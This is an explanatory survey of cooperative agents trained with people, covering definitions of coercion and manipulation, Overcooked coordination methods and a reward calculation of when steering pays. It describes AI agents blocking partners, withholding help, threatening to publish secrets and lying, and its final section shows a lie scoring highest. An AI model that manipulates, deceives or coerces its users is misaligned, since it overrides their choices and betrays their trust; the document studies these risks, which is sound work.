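# Agents trained to cooperate with people, and the risk that they coerce or steer human behaviour as they are built on large models

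## Cooperative agents, large models and the meaning of coercion

Cooperative agents are computer programs that work with people on a shared task. They include driving systems that share a junction with human drivers, video game characters on teams with human players, and assistants that hold conversations and operate software for a user. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named this area of study in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

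To work well with people, an agent has to learn how they react to what it does, and it can also use that knowledge to pressure them. For years this risk mattered little in practice, because researchers trained and tested most of these agents in small games, where the worst outcome was a poor score. Developers now apply similar training to large models that talk with people, remember them and act through other software. We don't know how far findings from the games apply to these models, and the question is hard even to state without some agreement on what counts as pressure.

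### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how programs coordinate with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen made of square tiles. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns 20 points for both cooks, whoever carried it. At every time step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile in front, for example to pick up or put down an onion. The cooks try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out.

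Suppose a person controls one cook and a program controls the other. The program is an *agent*: it observes a situation and chooses actions in it, step after step, in pursuit of a goal. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. Given where both cooks stand and what is in the pot, the policy assigns a probability to each of the six actions. The *reward* is the score, and here it is a *shared reward*, since both partners receive it for their joint result. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Training of this kind pushes up the expected value of

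$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a soup served 20 steps from now counts for about 16.4 points instead of 20. The sum contains soups and delays. It has no term for how the other cook came to do her part.

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) models a person as having a hidden strategy $z$, such as "fetch onions" or "see to the plates". Her next strategy $z'$ follows a probability distribution $P(z' \mid s, a, z)$, which depends on the situation $s$, the agent's action $a$ and her present strategy $z$. The dependence on $a$ represents *influence*, meaning a change in what a person does or believes that the agent's behaviour causes. If some of her strategies lead to more reward than others,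 training will favour the actions that bring those strategies about. This is *steering*, meaning influence that moves a person towards an outcome the agent's training rewards, whether or not she would approve of it.

Hong and colleagues changed the game to make steering worthwhile. Their kitchen has tomatoes as well as onions, and in one version a soup made only of tomatoes earns double. Someone playing by the ordinary scoring has no reason to prefer tomatoes, so an agent can raise the score by getting her to switch. The researchers say an agent might learn to leave a plate right next to the person so that she starts plating, or to stand between her and the onions until she stops using them, possibly for the rest of the game.

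A *foundation model* is a large model, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Such a model can also be an agent. It could read a written description of the kitchen and pick one of the six actions at each step, and with a chat window it could also talk to the other cook. An agent with only the six actions can't tell its partner that tomato soup is worth double, because it can only move itself and objects around the room.

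### Reasons, tricks and pressure

If the agent could speak and truthfully told its partner about the tomato bonus, which she could check on the scoreboard, it would be using *rational persuasion*, or influence through reasons and evidence that the person can examine. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about the choice. If the agent falsely said that the onions had run out, it would be manipulating her, even if the team scored more as a result.

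Manipulation is harder to define when it doesn't involve lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Some hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for that view because their targets notice them. Others think of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their standard example, a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it because the doctor has made clear that refusal will upset the doctor. The patient could refuse without great difficulty, but refusing is awkward. On this view, the difference between manipulation and coercion is partly one of degree.

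The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished more sharply between coercion, which interferes with a person's options, and manipulation, which leaves the options alone but perverts the way she chooses among them. This distinction helps classify what agents do, though pressure like the doctor's doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Two definitions of coercion from the AI literature cover different cases. Dafoe and colleagues define it as efforts to get something from another "through threats or the use of force". On this definition the coercer must be after something, but the attempt can fail. Akbulut and colleagues, who mention coercion mainly to distinguish it from manipulation, describe it as "forced restriction of the decision-making space". This doesn't require a demand, since someone who silently locks a door restricts the options of the person inside, whatever the reason for locking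 it.

The restriction definition can cover threats if it counts combined options, even though the victim of a robbery can still say no. Before the robber came, she could keep her wallet and stay unharmed, and now she can have only one of the two. The philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed threats in this way, as the closing of a combined option. On this view, it makes sense to use *coercion* for getting a person to comply either by threatening or imposing penalties or by removing her other options.

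*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition of coercion as restricting a person's *acceptable* alternatives. This qualification matters because when two cooks share a narrow kitchen, every action by one removes some option from the other, and most of these losses are too small for anyone to care about.

Calling something coercive also leaves open whether it is wrong. Dafoe and colleagues point out that contracts help people cooperate because each side accepts punishment for breach, and that many people think it good that parents can physically restrain a child from running into the road. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such cases coercion. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener distinguishes "moralised" views, which reserve the word for illegitimate proposals, from "non-moralised" views, which apply it equally to a robber's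 "give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot". The non-moralised usage is more convenient for studying agents, since an observer can record a threat without first deciding who was in the right.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern discussion starts from an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in slightly simplified form. A coercer P coerces a person Q into not doing some action A if and only if:

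1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The same scheme covers getting someone to act as well as stopping her. It excludes direct force, because a person dragged from a room makes no choice. It also requires the threat to succeed, so if Q defies it, P has only attempted coercion. Later writers have attacked both features, arguing that police officers and prisons use force and threats as parts of one activity, and that whether a victim gives in may depend only on her mood that day.

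The third condition raises a larger difficulty. "I will do C if and only if you do A" is the form of a threat, but any ordinary sale has the same form. Even "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on a *baseline*, the situation the person would otherwise be in. The proposal is a threat if the less attractive of its two outcomes would leave her worse off than the baseline. The robber's victim would normally keep her money and stay unharmed, so she faces a threat. A customer who declines a holiday package has no holiday, just as before, so the travel agent has only made an offer.

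This works as long as everyone agrees on what would normally happen, but Nozick devised a case in which they would not. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day promises to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what the slave can predict, because the worst outcome is the usual beating, but a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat another human being. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a world without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

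Critics wondered why preferences should count only when the baselines diverge. Michael Gorr proposed letting preferences decide every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so his proposal seems to imply that a utility coerces its customers when it threatens to cut off those who do not pay. Alan Wertheimer chose a moral baseline, on which a proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice except to give in. David Zimmerman's baseline was the situation she would be in without interference from the person making the proposal. An employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute islander may be making a genuine offer, but Zimmerman would call it coercive if the employer had been preventing anyone from building a boat.

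None of these baselines is clearly best, but the purely predictive one has a particular problem with trained agents, because people's expectations of an agent come from how it has behaved. If an agent makes the same coercive demand every day, the demand becomes part of the normal course of events, and by the predictive baseline it is no longer a threat.

### Four cases

An agent sets a plate within a person's reach so that she will start plating. This is clearly not coercion, because the agent uses no threats or force and leaves all her options open. It is a nudge, a change to the setting in which someone chooses. Whether it is also manipulation is less clear. One argument that it isn't is that the plate has to go somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges by pointing out that a passenger on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people,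 but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Still, the person in the kitchen can see the plate and walk past it. Only a strict version of the hidden-influence view would object, because she can see the plate but doesn't know why it is there.

An agent stands in front of the onions until the person turns to tomatoes. Under the restriction definition this is coercion, at least on a small scale, because she cannot get to the onions. It does not meet Nozick's conditions, because the agent has announced no consequence and she has no choice about getting past. Under the threats-or-force definition, the answer depends on whether standing in someone's way is force. Kiener treats imprisonment as physical coercion, and blocking a path is imprisonment on a very small scale. But tomatoes make a perfectly good soup, so this is not coercion if coercion requires the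 loss of every *acceptable* alternative.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the person may go on avoiding onions after the agent has moved away and nothing restricts her. This is harder to classify than the blocking itself. She may have formed a harmless habit, or she may expect the agent to block her again, in which case the earlier blocking now works much as a threat would. Her movements on the screen could be identical either way. Cooks in a cramped kitchen also get in each other's way by accident, so a recording of the game alone would not show whether there was ever any pressure.

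In the withheld-help case, a counter divides the kitchen, the onions are on the agent's side, and the agent stops passing them over until the person does what it requires. This is the most disputed of the four cases because whether it counts as coercion depends on the baseline used to judge if she is worse off. If the agent has been passing onions all along, she expects more of them, and stopping makes her worse off than she expected to be. If they have only just met, she has less basis for expecting any.

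The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* recounts a similar case from Nozick, in which a drug dealer refuses to keep supplying a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer expects the drugs but has no moral claim to them, so the expected and moral baselines differ in the opposite direction from the slave case. Under Nozick's rule, this is a threat because the customer prefers the expected course. A rights-based account may not count it as one. The same notes describe someone who demands an exorbitant sum for an easy, riskless rescue from drowning. On a rights-based account, that demand, however repellent, is not a threat if a stranger has no duty to rescue.

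A commercial assistant differs from a passing stranger because the user has paid for its help or a company has promised it to her. She therefore has some claim to the help as well as expecting it. If the assistant stopped halfway through a task and refused to finish without, say, a favourable review, it would be making a threat by both the predictive and the moral baseline. An assistant that declined to transfer money until the user confirmed her identity would also be withholding help until she complied, but few people would object. She has no claim to an unchecked transfer, and the condition protects her. Whether it is coercive to withhold help until a person complies therefore depends on the details of the case.

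*The threat to publish.* An agent tells a person that it will release damaging information about her unless she does as it says. This is coercion on the threats-or-force definition, and also on the restriction definition, because she can no longer both refuse and keep her secret. If she gives in because of the threat, it also meets Nozick's conditions. The remaining dispute is about why the threat is wrong when publication would be legitimate in itself. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is permissible, but on one view it is wrong to tie the report to an unrelated demand.

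Under Nozick's success condition, an agent that threatens a person has not coerced her if she refuses. That may be the right test for a court deciding whether she is to blame for what she did under threat. But for anyone assessing the agent, the attempt itself is what matters, so the wording of Dafoe and colleagues, which stresses efforts, is the better guide.

### Operators and training

An agent may make the same threat because a fraudster told it to extort money or because threats were rewarded in training. The first case is usually called *misuse* and the second *learned behaviour*. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* separates people who use their agents against other people from agents that steer their own users, and adds two more sources of risk. Outsiders may hijack an agent with planted instructions, and advertisers, platform operators and others with no hostile intent may shape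 its behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. The paper's example is an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may serve her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's compliance requirement.

A model might manipulate people because it was instructed to, or because it tends to do so without being told, and these two routes call for different tests. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments in which people conversed with a language model. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it a covert goal without telling it to manipulate. Comparing the conditions helps to separate the two routes, but the experimenters still supplied the goal in the second condition, so that condition does not isolate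 what training alone would produce.

The line between what designers intend and what an agent learns is not always clear in training either. Hong and colleagues wanted their agent to influence people and chose rewards that encouraged it, but they did not write a rule telling it to stand in front of the onions. If an agent learned to do so, it would have picked up the tactic in training while pursuing an aim its designers had chosen.

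It is harder to call pressure from an agent coercion when the agent learned the behaviour in training than when someone misused it. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume that coercion needs a person or group behind it, and that mere circumstances cannot coerce. Nozick's first condition also requires an aim. A fraudster who uses an agent meets both requirements. If the pressure came from training and nobody intended it, a strict reader could conclude that the victim was harmed by circumstances and not coerced. This is less of a problem for *coercee-focused* accounts, a term from *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, which explain coercion by how the situation of the person being coerced changes. They can describe most of what happens without a theory of the agent's mind. For manipulation, the philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that the influencer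 need only be negligent, using a method without regard to whether it shows the other person any real reasons. A policy trained only on a score comes close to that description, since the score does not depend on the person's reasons.

It seems sensible to define coercion by what the agent does and what the person faces, and to treat intention and blame separately. A user who is locked out of her files until she complies has the same problem whether a fraudster told the agent to threaten her or the agent did so unprompted. The remedies differ, because banning the fraudster's account would not stop an agent that makes threats without being told to.

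### Three senses of scale

People who worry about such agents "at scale" may have different concerns in mind. One is *capability*. A larger or better-trained model may predict more accurately what a person will do next, which can help an agent either cooperate with that person or threaten them. Another is *reach*. An agent that slightly shifts one person's choice has little effect, but the same policy can run in millions of conversations at once, and Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to a society.

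The third is the *range of actions*, which can grow even if the other two do not. A modest model with access to someone's email has means of pressure that a highly skilled Overcooked player lacks. With its six actions, an Overcooked agent can place the plate, block the onions and withhold help. But it cannot state its terms, so the person would have to infer them from when the supply of onions stops and starts. It also cannot threaten to publish anything, because the game contains no secrets and no way to send a message.

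## How agents are trained to work with people they have not met

In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent needs some idea of what the other cook will do next. No person will play for the tens of millions to billions of time steps that a training run lasts, so developers train the agent with artificial partners and hope that what it learns carries over to people. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner the agent never met in training.

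Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write the goal in a form that fits most of the methods in use. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\big[\,J(\pi, h)\,\big]$$

where $h$ is the policy of a partner, $P$ is the distribution of partners (how often each way of playing turns up among people), and $J$ is the expected shared reward when the two play together, with later rewards counting for less as before. Nobody knows $P$. A developer has to put some collection of artificial partners in its place, and that choice amounts to an assumption about people. If the assumption is wrong, the agent becomes very good at working with someone who doesn't exist.

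### Self-play and private conventions

In *self-play* an agent trains with copies of itself, so $P$ contains a single partner. Self-play produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, and Carroll and colleagues examined why it might not do as well at cooperation. One reason is that an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent, but a partner's unexpected moves can hurt it. In a small example of theirs, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. When the reward is shared, an agent may choose a plan that earns 8 points if its partner plays her part, but get 1 point when she does something else.

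Copies also settle into habits that nobody else shares. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, two cooks walk around a central counter and work smoothly if both go in the same direction. Once both copies go clockwise, neither gains by turning round alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that training then stops producing new situations to learn from, whereas in a competitive game each player keeps finding new ways to beat the other. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, programs that trained together came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

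Researchers measure the problem with *cross-play*, pairing agents that were trained separately by the same method. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that self-play agents in Coordination Ring scored 287 on average with copies of themselves and 41 with separately trained partners. In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and each depends on the other, the score fell from 200 to 10.

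When self-play agents work with people, their behaviour looks a lot like pressure. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents in Coordination Ring kept colliding with anyone who came the other way until that person yielded. The agents influenced the person's route, but training never rewarded them for this, since the copies they trained with always went round in the direction they expected. They block people because they have not learned to do anything else.

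### Training against an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues replaced the copy with a *partner model*, a learned imitation of how people act. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the positions of the cooks, food and pots, which of six actions a person would take next, a method called behaviour cloning. The imitation was crude and sometimes walked into the other cook over and over, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same spot. Finally, they trained the agent by reinforcement learning, starting in self-play and gradually switching to the imitation as its partner. The agent therefore learns whatever scores best with a partner that plays roughly as people do, rather than learning to copy people.

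Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the agents trained with one another, and in the other two it scored about as well as the best of them. In Coordination Ring, it tended to move in the same direction as the person when carrying onions to the pot. But when going to collect a finished soup, it still took the shorter path even if a person was standing in it.

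This training method assumes that people will play like the people in the recordings and keep playing that way, but the participants adapted to their partners. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, and people learned to keep clear of it. The researchers note that an agent trained with an imitation of the recorded players can't learn to take advantage of such learning, because the imitation never adapts. This limitation is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about steering. The agent can still learn that the imitation acts differently when a plate is near, but it has no chance to learn that a partner can be taught.

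### A population of partners, some of them bad

Recording people is expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dropped the recordings and built a varied crowd of artificial partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting points, so that they arrive at different conventions. Save each one untrained, half-trained (when it reaches about half its final score) and fully trained.
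2. Freeze all 96 saved partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from the pool.

The frozen partners do not learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. It meets clockwise and anticlockwise partners, and also some that can barely cook. Including these weak partners in the pool greatly improved the results. With an imitation of a human player, agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool held only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

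In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and kitchens, earning ten cents per dish. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play or imitation-trained agents. People also preferred it to every alternative, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). It used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people do, while the other agents kept to one. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

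Fictitious Co-Play assumes that people resemble someone partway through learning to maximise the game's score. Yu and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. In one of their kitchens, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so every partner in the training pool learned to cook onions. When the trained agent was paired with someone who dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes, it put onions in their pot, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

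Their remedy is to give each practice partner its own hidden reward, a weighted sum of game events such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, with the weights drawn at random. One partner may be rewarded for picking up tomatoes and another penalised for carrying plates. The final agent trains with a selection of these partners, and people rated it more helpful than the alternatives. But it is still trained to maximise the game's score. It learns to treat a partner's preference for tomatoes only as a fact about the partner's behaviour, and to adjust to it if that raises the score.

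Training with a varied pool of partners does not always teach an agent to do the work its partner leaves undone. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with scripted partners who do only part of the work. When the partner filled the pot but never started it cooking, a self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game and never served a soup. When the partner plated and served but never fetched onions, the same agent did almost nothing. The Fictitious Co-Play agent focused on plating in much the same way, whereas the paper's own agent, PopPlay, put in about five onions per game when its partner added none.

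### Partners drawn from a generative model

However large a pool is, it contains a fixed list of partners, and real people fall in the gaps between them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill the gaps with a model that can produce new partners on demand. Their method, GAMMA, starts from a large set of recorded games, played either by artificial agents or by people. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers, written $z$, which stand for something like style and skill. Another, the decoder, takes $z$ and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. After training, the researchers can pick a fresh $z$ at random and let the decoder play as that person. The objective becomes

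$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\,J(\pi, h_z)\,\big]$$

where $h_z$ is the decoder playing in style $z$ and $p(z)$ is the distribution from which the styles come. If a little human data is available, the researchers shift $p(z)$ so that it centres on the average $z$ of real players, and retrain the model slightly on their games.

The method assumes that people's styles are mixtures of styles already in the data. It also fixes $z$ for a whole game, so a GAMMA partner reacts to what is happening in the kitchen but keeps the same underlying style. In the model of Hong and colleagues, a person's strategy could change in response to the agent.

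Eighty people played one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version with both onions and tomatoes. The table gives average scores. MEP is a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards variety in the pool.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | With tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, trained on that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
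| GAMMA, trained on the MEP pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, trained on human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, MEP pool plus human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The gains over Fictitious Co-Play are large, but the other gains are less consistent than the averages suggest. The improvement over the MEP pool in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant, and neither was the best agent's lead over plain imitation in the tomato kitchen. The results also depend on the practice partners used to train the model. Another pool of partners had never learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA trained on that pool didn't learn to use them either.

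The plain imitation method beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens here, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Some of this difference probably comes from how each team built the method it was comparing against. Liang and colleagues started their Fictitious Co-Play pool from 8 agents instead of 32, and Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen for their imitations, fewer than Liang and colleagues had for most kitchens. Any single ranking of these methods therefore deserves little weight.

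### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, even by self-play. Jha and colleagues tried this and called the method Cross-environment Cooperation. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\,J_m(\pi, \pi)\,\big]$$

where $m$ is a kitchen, $\mathcal{M}$ is a distribution of kitchens and $J_m$ is the expected score in kitchen $m$. The partner is once again a copy, as the repeated $\pi$ shows. The hope is that a private habit such as "always go clockwise" won't survive in kitchens where it makes no sense, and that the habits which do survive, such as getting out of the way, will be ones that strangers share.

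The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem in which two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents agree on who goes up and who goes down, and fail with strangers who agreed the opposite. An agent trained with squares and starting points in random places scored 0.931 with strangers on a version it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. But this method too has trouble when there are several right answers. When the researchers added a second pair of squares that also earned points, the agent's score fell to 0.404, although Fictitious Co-Play scored only 0.251.

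For Overcooked, they wrote a program that can generate about $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, clears out everything else, and places onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random while keeping everything the cooks need within reach. Agents trained for 3 billion time steps under every method. The new agents never saw the five standard kitchens in training, whereas the others trained on one of them at a time.

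The researchers then tested all the agents in 100 new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero in every one. E3T, until then the best method for a single kitchen, trains by self-play with some randomness in the partner's moves and a network that predicts what the partner will do. Both kinds of agent had apparently learned sequences such as "go to the third square from the left and interact" instead of learning that soup needs onions. The test is harsh for an agent that has seen only one room, but a household robot would face it in a new house. When the researchers gave a Cross-environment agent extra practice in one standard kitchen, it got better there and worse in the new ones.

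In a first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, adding E3T's random partners cut the average score with strangers in the standard kitchens from 131 to 28, perhaps because the combination needs larger networks and longer training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has since reported a combination that outperforms existing methods when paired with both imitations of people and real people.

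Jha and colleagues end by saying it is unclear whether a similar approach could produce a machine able to harm strangers across a wide range of situations, and they ask others to investigate. Such a caution is unusual in this literature.

### The best score and the preferred partner

The same researchers recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played rounds of 200 time steps with different agents in random order, without being told how the agents had been trained. After each round, they answered seven questions, including how well the agent adapted and how frustrating it was.

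E3T earned the highest scores. The Cross-environment agents came next, well ahead of Fictitious Co-Play, in kitchens where their basic version had never trained. But people gave the Cross-environment agents the highest ratings on all seven questions, and rated the version with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T ($p < 0.01$). They found the Cross-environment agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and bumped into them least often.

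Jha and colleagues argue that an agent can score well while forcing its human partner to adapt to it, or while ignoring her and doing the whole job alone. If an agent always walks clockwise and never yields, a sensible partner will start walking clockwise too after a few collisions, and the pair will then make soups at a good rate. Her concessions show up in the score only as a small loss at the start.

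Liang and colleagues point out that in tests with people, a capable person can make up for a poor agent by doing the work herself, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad agents. Their participants also got better from game to game, and about half called themselves novices at Overcooked. The scores therefore partly reflect the person's skill at coping with the agent, which can be mistaken for the agent's skill at coordination.

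Other studies also found a gap between how well agents scored and how much people liked them. Strouse and colleagues found no significant difference in deliveries between the imitation-trained agent and one that had trained in a large group of learning agents, yet people clearly preferred the imitation-trained one. In Liang and colleagues' tomato kitchen, GAMMA trained on human games scored no better than plain imitation, but people rated it more favourably.

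None of this proves that E3T forced anyone, because a collision count doesn't show who gave way, and a person can find an agent frustrating merely because it is clumsy. Jha and colleagues also suggest a more benign reason for the Cross-environment agents' lower score: an agent that goes along with a person's bad plan will serve fewer soups than one that presses on with its own good plan. Many people would accept fewer soups in a game if the agent went along with them, but they might not accept a worse result if the task were urgent. But a developer who picks agents by score alone will pick the one that presses on, without learning what it was like to work with.

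### Blocked squares and partners who adapt

Newer work complicates the idea that score and comfort pull apart. Kang and colleagues create variety by making some situations costly for the practice partners. A partner in training receives

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha \,\mathbf{1}[\,s_{t+1} \in \tilde S\,]$$

where $\tilde S$ is a small set of penalised situations, $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty and the last term equals 1 when the partners enter one of them. In practice the penalty grows as they get closer. A partner who avoids the top left corner will find another way round, and by changing $\tilde S$ the researchers get many such partners without rebuilding the kitchen. They gradually stop penalising essential situations, such as picking up a plate, because a partner who can't do that is no use to practise with. The final agent plays for the ordinary reward, partly with copies of itself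 and partly with these partners, and isn't told what they are avoiding.

In Coordination Ring, this agent scored 316 with strangers, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. Forty people then played with it and with rival agents. It had the highest score in all five standard kitchens, the fewest collisions per soup and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. In the same tests, Cross-environment Cooperation did clearly worse with strangers than Fictitious Co-Play in two of the four kitchens reported in detail, although Jha and colleagues had found it ahead on average across all five.

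The kitchens limit what we can conclude from any of these results. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchens offer only onions and a single recipe. An agent may therefore be unsure where its partner is going, but it always knows which dish she is trying to make.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen with three possible salads, each needing one ingredient from either side of a counter. The cooks can't talk, so they must agree on a salad by watching each other over several games. The researchers object that earlier methods train agents with partners who stay the same, whereas people adjust to the agent while it adjusts to them. Letting two learning agents adapt to each other doesn't solve this, because they return to private conventions. Agents trained that way succeeded every time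 with their training partner but 19% of the time with others.

NestRL trains agents to adapt, one layer at a time. The first layer is a set of simple hand-written partners that never adapt. A second group of agents trains with them and learns to work out which salad the partner is making. The researchers then freeze that group and train the final agent with it. Since each layer learns with partners that are not learning, no pair can invent a code together. Agents trained in the usual way with five existing methods succeeded in 35 to 56% of games with adaptive partners they had not met. Using the same five methods in layers raised the success rate to between 68 and 92%.

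Twenty-five people played with the NestRL agent and with PACE, a strong existing method that had trained with fixed partners. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Teams improved over a series of games with NestRL but stayed at the same level with PACE. The participants also rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive.

The middle layer had learned to wait and see which salad its partner would choose. The final agent, having practised with partners who wait, learned to choose first. With artificial partners, it committed before the other cook in about 80% of games, and in 84% of those the other cook took up its choice. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which models how people adapt can steer the pair towards a shared plan, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) makes influence over teammates an explicit aim of training. The 84% figure doesn't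 show how often people followed. It would hardly matter in this kitchen if they did, since any finished salad counts as a success, but for the same reason the score wouldn't show that a person had wanted the lettuce salad and gone along with the tomato one.

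## Theory: when a shared reward favours steering or threats

An agent loses very little by choosing a salad before the other cook does, but other ways of steering a partner use up time. Whether they raise the score depends on how long they take, how often they work and how much of the game remains afterwards.

### The price of blocking the onions

Suppose the team earns 1 point per time step while the partner cooks onion soup and 2 points per step while she cooks tomato soup. She starts with onions. The agent can leave her alone, or it can stand in front of the onions for 5 steps, during which the team earns nothing. Blocking converts her to tomatoes for the rest of the game with probability 0.6, and otherwise she goes back to onions. Once the blocking is over, the team therefore earns $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ points per step on average. In a game of $T$ steps, the two choices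 earn

$$\text{leave her alone: } T \qquad\qquad \text{block: } 1.6\,(T-5)$$

Blocking her earns 8 points over 10 steps, compared with 10 for leaving her alone. Over 20 steps, it earns 24, compared with 20. The two options earn the same at about 13 steps, and in any longer game the policy with the highest expected reward includes blocking her.

More generally, if an attempt takes $c$ steps and works with probability $p$, it is worthwhile when $T > c(1+p)/p$. The required game length grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so it is never worth blocking a partner who doesn't respond. An agent whose practice partners never adapt will therefore leave the onions alone, even if real people would have given way. Discounting has the same effect as a short game. If the game never ends, blocking is worthwhile only if $1.6\,\gamma^5 > 1$, which holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.91 and is easily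 met at 0.99.

The best policy also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In the 20-step game, a failed attempt leaves 15 steps, which is still above the 13-step threshold. If a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, it earns 16 points on average, while giving up earns 15, so the best policy is to block her again. In this example, the agent blocks its partner more if she resists than if she gives in.

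Suppose the agent also has a quicker option. It can spend one step putting a tomato within her reach or, if it has a chat window, telling her about the bonus, and this also works with probability 0.6. The average is then $19 \times 1.6 = 30.4$ points, so the agent should give the hint and leave the onions free. But if the hint worked less than about 26% of the time because people mostly ignored it, one round of blocking would earn more. A lie that the onions have run out also takes one step, and if people believed it 90% of the time, it would earn 36.1 points, more than either the hint or blocking. The reward depends only on how many steps an attempt takes and how often it works, so it treats a helpful hint no differently from an obstruction or a lie. This can work in a person's favour, since an agent that can explain itself quickly and convincingly has less to gain from getting in her way.

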